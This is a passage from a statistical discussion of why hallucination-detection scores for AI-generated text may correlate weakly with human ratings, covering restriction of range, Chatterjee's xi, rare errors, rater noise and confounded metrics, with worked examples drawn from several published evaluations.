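Cherif's composite score, HalluScore, had a correlation of 0.103 with answer quality after two of its components were reversed (reported p = 0.04). Even if that p-value is right, the score accounts for only about 1% of the variance in quality (0.103² = 0.011).

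The p-value also doesn't fit the sample size. Cherif held out 30% of 600 responses for this test, or 180. A correlation of 0.103 in 180 responses has a p-value of about 0.17 and a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.25. At that correlation, a p-value of 0.04 would require about 400 responses. The other 70% is 420 responses, so the reported p-value may come from the wrong part of the split, but that is a guess. The uncertainty is probably greater than the 95% interval indicates, because four models answered the same 150 questions.

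The correlation was −0.208 before the change of direction. If that figure comes from the same 180 responses, its p-value is about 0.005, so the evidence that the original score ran in the wrong direction is much stronger than the evidence that the corrected one works.

Neither figure involves human ratings. Cherif measured quality by automatically matching responses to reference answers and lists a comparison with expert labels as future work.

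### Stories that are too alike

A correlation can also be low in a large test, often because the stories cover too little of the scale. Among the five invented stories with the lowest scores, A to E, rho is 0.58, and among the five with the highest, F to J, it is 0.41. Pairwise accuracy also falls, from 84% for all ten stories to 75% for A to E and 67% for F to J. Splitting the stories removes the easy comparisons between the two ends of the scale, so both measures fall even though the scores are the same.

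For Pearson's r, there is a formula for the effect:

restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the correlation in the full range and u is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow group divided by their standard deviation in the full range. It assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. If r is 0.6 and the narrow group has half the spread, the correlation falls to 0.35.

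The name count in StoryScore would probably produce many tied scores. Before fine-tuning, the average share of unsupported names in the stories that Argese and colleagues tested was only 0.043. If every story contained ten names, the smallest score above 0 would be 0.1, so at least 57% of the stories would have scored 0. The count couldn't rank those stories against each other.

Editors can also restrict the range. If they use a score to screen out risky stories and then test it on the ones they published, they have already removed the stories on which the score was most likely to be right.

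The check compares the spread of scores in the test with the spread among the stories the editor will apply the score to. If the test scores vary less, people should rate a wider sample of stories. If both spreads are equally narrow, the low correlation is correct for that editor's stories, and adjusting it upwards would describe a wider range of stories than the editor sees.

The choice of stories can also raise a correlation. Sui and colleagues chose six stories that spanned the range of their score, so that even a small test could distinguish them. This is a sensible way to get more from a few ratings, but it tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample would.

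### An association that changes direction

Suppose seven stories, in order from the lowest score to the highest, have ratings of 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ratings depend on the score, but rho is 0 because the fall in the first half cancels the rise in the second. A score based on how much a model's answers vary could produce this pattern if the model makes some serious mistakes every time and others only once.

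Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, introduced a measure, xi, that can detect such patterns. It puts the stories in order of score and checks whether neighbours have similar ratings. Let rᵢ be the number of stories whose rating is no higher than that of story i, and lᵢ the number whose rating is no lower. Then

xi = 1 − nΣ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / [2Σlᵢ(n − lᵢ)].

For the seven stories, the r values are 7, 5, 3, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each of the six steps between neighbours is 2, which makes 12 in total. The l values are 2, 4, 6, 7, 6, 4 and 2, so Σlᵢ(n − lᵢ) is 56, and

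xi = 1 − (7 × 12)/(2 × 56) = 0.25.

In very large samples, xi is 0 only if the score and the ratings are unrelated, and 1 only if the score determines the rating exactly. In small samples it can't reach 1, and these seven ratings would give only 0.625 even in perfect rising order. The value of 0.25 here isn't strong evidence of a pattern, since 117 of the 630 different orders of these ratings, or 19%, give a value at least as high.

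Xi is a poor substitute for rho when the association runs in one direction. It is only 0.19 for the ten invented stories, lower than its value for the seven stories with a rho of 0. Chatterjee also warns that tests based on xi are sometimes less powerful than slower alternatives.

Xi doesn't show the direction of an association either. With a very large set of stories, xi is close to 1 whether a score ranks them perfectly or exactly backwards. *The monotone part of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) uses isotonic regression to work out how much of xi a rising relationship can explain. *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) makes the broader point that a single value of xi gives limited information about how two quantities are related.

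Xi also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Chatterjee calculated it for 700 measurements of sweet peas that Francis Galton collected in 1875. Xi was about 0.11 for predicting the size of a daughter plant's peas from the mother's, but 0.92 for predicting the mother's from the daughter's. The second value is high because each recorded daughter size occurs with only one mother size, probably due to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. For a risk score, the useful direction is predicting the rating from the score.

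Plotting the average human rating in each bin of risk scores is the simplest way to check whether the association changes direction. If it seems to, the same change should appear in a new set of stories.

### Too few errors to find

If most stories are flawless, even an excellent score will have a low rho. Suppose 71 of the 76 stories have no errors and get a 1, while the other five all get a 2. A continuous score that puts those five at the top has a rho of only 0.43, because it also ranks the 71 flawless stories, which the ratings leave tied. On these stories, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 has a rho of only 0.26.

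The first check is to count the stories at each rating. If nearly all of them share one rating, the AUROC is more informative than rho, but it will be imprecise because it depends on only a few bad stories.

Cherif's results show how misleading an AUROC can be when it rests on only a few hallucinations. On multiple-choice science questions, only 5 of 200 responses were hallucinated. A method that compares a model's repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.932, with a 95% interval of 0.883 to 0.976. All five hallucinations came from the same model, and the AUROC falls to 0.778 when only that model's responses are included, so part of the higher figure must come from differences between models. The AUROC was undefined for the other three models because they produced no hallucinations.

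To get enough bad stories, an editor can add some that are likely to contain errors, such as stories from a weaker model. The score then has to separate good and bad stories within each model, because otherwise it may only be detecting the weaker model's style.

### Noisy ratings and the creativity metrics

Disagreement between raters also shrinks a correlation, but it can explain only so much. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) is a useful test case. It compares seven automatic measures with human ratings of 200 short stories, 100 by people and 100 by language models. People rated the stories on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and elaboration.

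Most of the rank correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording does not already appear on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity.

The ratings were probably noisy, as each story had an average of only 2.21 ratings. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.2, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.36, and correcting for this would raise the observed correlation from 0.07 to about 0.12. The 95% interval for the observed value is about −0.07 to 0.21, and the same correction would raise its upper end to 0.35. Noise could therefore be masking a modest association, but it is very unlikely to be masking a strong one. A true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.07 only if the averages had a reliability of about 0.02, which would make them almost pure noise.

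Another source of error may be that some people rated an Italian translation while the automatic measures scored the English text. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in both languages.

The largest positive correlation in the study was 0.29, between rated elaboration and the repetitiveness of a story's grammar. The study compared seven measures with 11 qualities, giving 77 correlations, and about four of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A correlation of 0.29 in 200 stories is weak, but chance doesn't explain it, even allowing for all 77 tests.

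Tutone and colleagues also used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, as a judge. It gave all 100 AI-written stories a 5 for creativity, so the correlation between its creativity scores and human ratings of those stories is undefined, not zero. On the human-written stories, Kendall's tau-b between the judge and the raters was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, and seven of the 11 correlations were significant. Tutone and colleagues write in their discussion that the judge "completely failed to correlate" with people, but the results for human-written stories show a weak correlation.

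When a hallucination score shows little or no association with human ratings, researchers can check whether noise in the ratings is the explanation by having people rate some of the stories again. If the new ratings agree well with the old ones, noise is not the explanation. Sui and colleagues could rule out noise as a major problem in their test because the average of their five experts' ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.92.

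### A score that measures something else

A score can work well and still measure the wrong thing. Several of the detectors that Argese and colleagues tried flagged analogies, so their scores would tend to rise with a story's creativity. A language model's instructions can cause the same problem. Kulkarni and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to sort dialogue responses into five categories, and counted a response as hallucinated if it added anything to the source, even something consistent with it. In a science story, that rule would flag every analogy the task asked for, though it may be reasonable for factual dialogue.

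To check whether a score tracks creativity instead of hallucination, raters can judge both for each story. If the score has a correlation of 0.05 with hallucination and 0.4 with creativity, adding more stories or raters won't help, because the score needs a different design. The same check works for length and needs no extra ratings. A score's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures, as the Creativity Index shows.

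### No signal at all

A score may also contain no information about hallucination. The record of existing metrics makes this fairly plausible for any new one. Kulkarni and colleagues compared six metrics with human labels on five sets of dialogue responses and answers. They judged metrics with continuous scores by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct (precision) against the share of hallucinations caught (recall). They judged metrics with yes-or-no labels by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for hallucinated responses and another for sound ones, then averages the two, weighted by how common each kind of response is. By their figures, guessing gets about 0.5 on either measure.

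| Metric | Lowest result | Highest result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge (weighted F1) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Questions and answers based on the text | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue (weighted F1) | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Similarity in meaning to the source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Trained consistency evaluator | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

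Most of the metrics did well on some data and no better than guessing on other data. A score that does badly on one kind of text may therefore still be useful on another, and one that does well may not work on stories. The models are now old, and none of these tests used stories or rank correlations with graded ratings.

A score with no signal can also get a high weighted F1 when most responses are hallucinated. In one set of 2,950 dialogue responses, about 83% were hallucinated. The consistency evaluator labelled all but one of them as hallucinated and got a weighted F1 of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of Critic, the dialogue classifier. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has a limited understanding of hallucination. But they had chosen its cut-off to maximize weighted F1, and on a data set like this, the best cut-off for a weak score flags nearly everything. The labels therefore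 reflect the make-up of the data set more than the evaluator's ability. AUROC would avoid this problem, because a score with no signal gets about 0.5 whatever the share of hallucinated responses.

### When a weak score is worth using

An editor who can check only some of the stories has to choose them somehow, and a weak score may be better than choosing at random. Suppose there are 100 stories, the editor has time to check 20, and the aim is to find the 20 worst. If scores and ratings follow bell curves, the expected results are:

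| Correlation | Worst stories found | Worst stories missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the editor finds about 65% more of the worst stories for the same work, which is a good reason to use the score if it takes almost no effort to calculate. With a correlation of 0.1, the editor finds less than one extra bad story, which may not justify running the score.

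In Cherif's study, the method of comparing repeated answers had a modest AUROC of 0.638 over all 600 responses. Among the 75 responses with the highest risk scores, 73% were hallucinated, compared with 57% of all responses and 36% of the 75 with the lowest scores. An editor who checked the 75 highest-scoring responses would find about 55 hallucinated ones, compared with an expected 42 if they chose 75 at random. Some of that gain probably comes from picking out the harder subject areas, which an editor could do without any score.

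The main danger, shown in the last column of the table, is that bad stories go unchecked. Even with a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the worst stories are missed, so a low score is no reason to call a story safe. The editor should spend some of the checking time on a random sample of low-scoring stories, which also gives an estimate of how many bad ones the score misses.

### Explanations that no result could refute

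Every cause in this section is real, but a developer can also use them as a series of excuses to avoid ever giving up a score. If the score has a rho of 0.05, the developer can blame the raters. If better raters make no difference, the developer can say the stories were too alike. If a wider range of stories makes no difference either, the developer can say that the relationship is curved or that the score works only for certain audiences.

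Testing several explanations on the same data also creates false positives. Suppose the developer tests ten versions of the score or subsets of the stories, and none has a real association with the ratings. If the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

However, one poor result is not always enough reason to drop a score. The ten invented stories have a true pattern that almost disappears if we look only at the upper five. An explanation for a weak result is worth taking seriously if it makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. If the cause is noisy ratings, rho should rise when more people rate the same stories, and if it is a narrow range, rho should rise in a wider sample. Before collecting the new ratings, the developer should state how large a rise to expect and which result would count as failure.

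Cherif's reversals show what can go wrong otherwise. Three of the six detection methods seemed to score in the wrong direction, so Cherif reversed their scores. Cherif attributes two of the reversals to small models' correct answers being more varied than their wrong ones, and to retrieved documents supporting the correct answers less. Cherif reports the reversals openly and sensibly advises others to check a score's direction on labelled data before using it.

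But with 600 responses, the AUROC of a score with no signal would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.024. After the reversal, the language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.510 and the measure of how much answers varied had 0.527. Neither is clearly different from guessing, so there may have been no reversed signal to explain. The third method, which checks claims against retrieved documents, had an AUROC of 0.454 after the reversal. On the full set of responses, it would have had 0.546 if Cherif had not reversed it.
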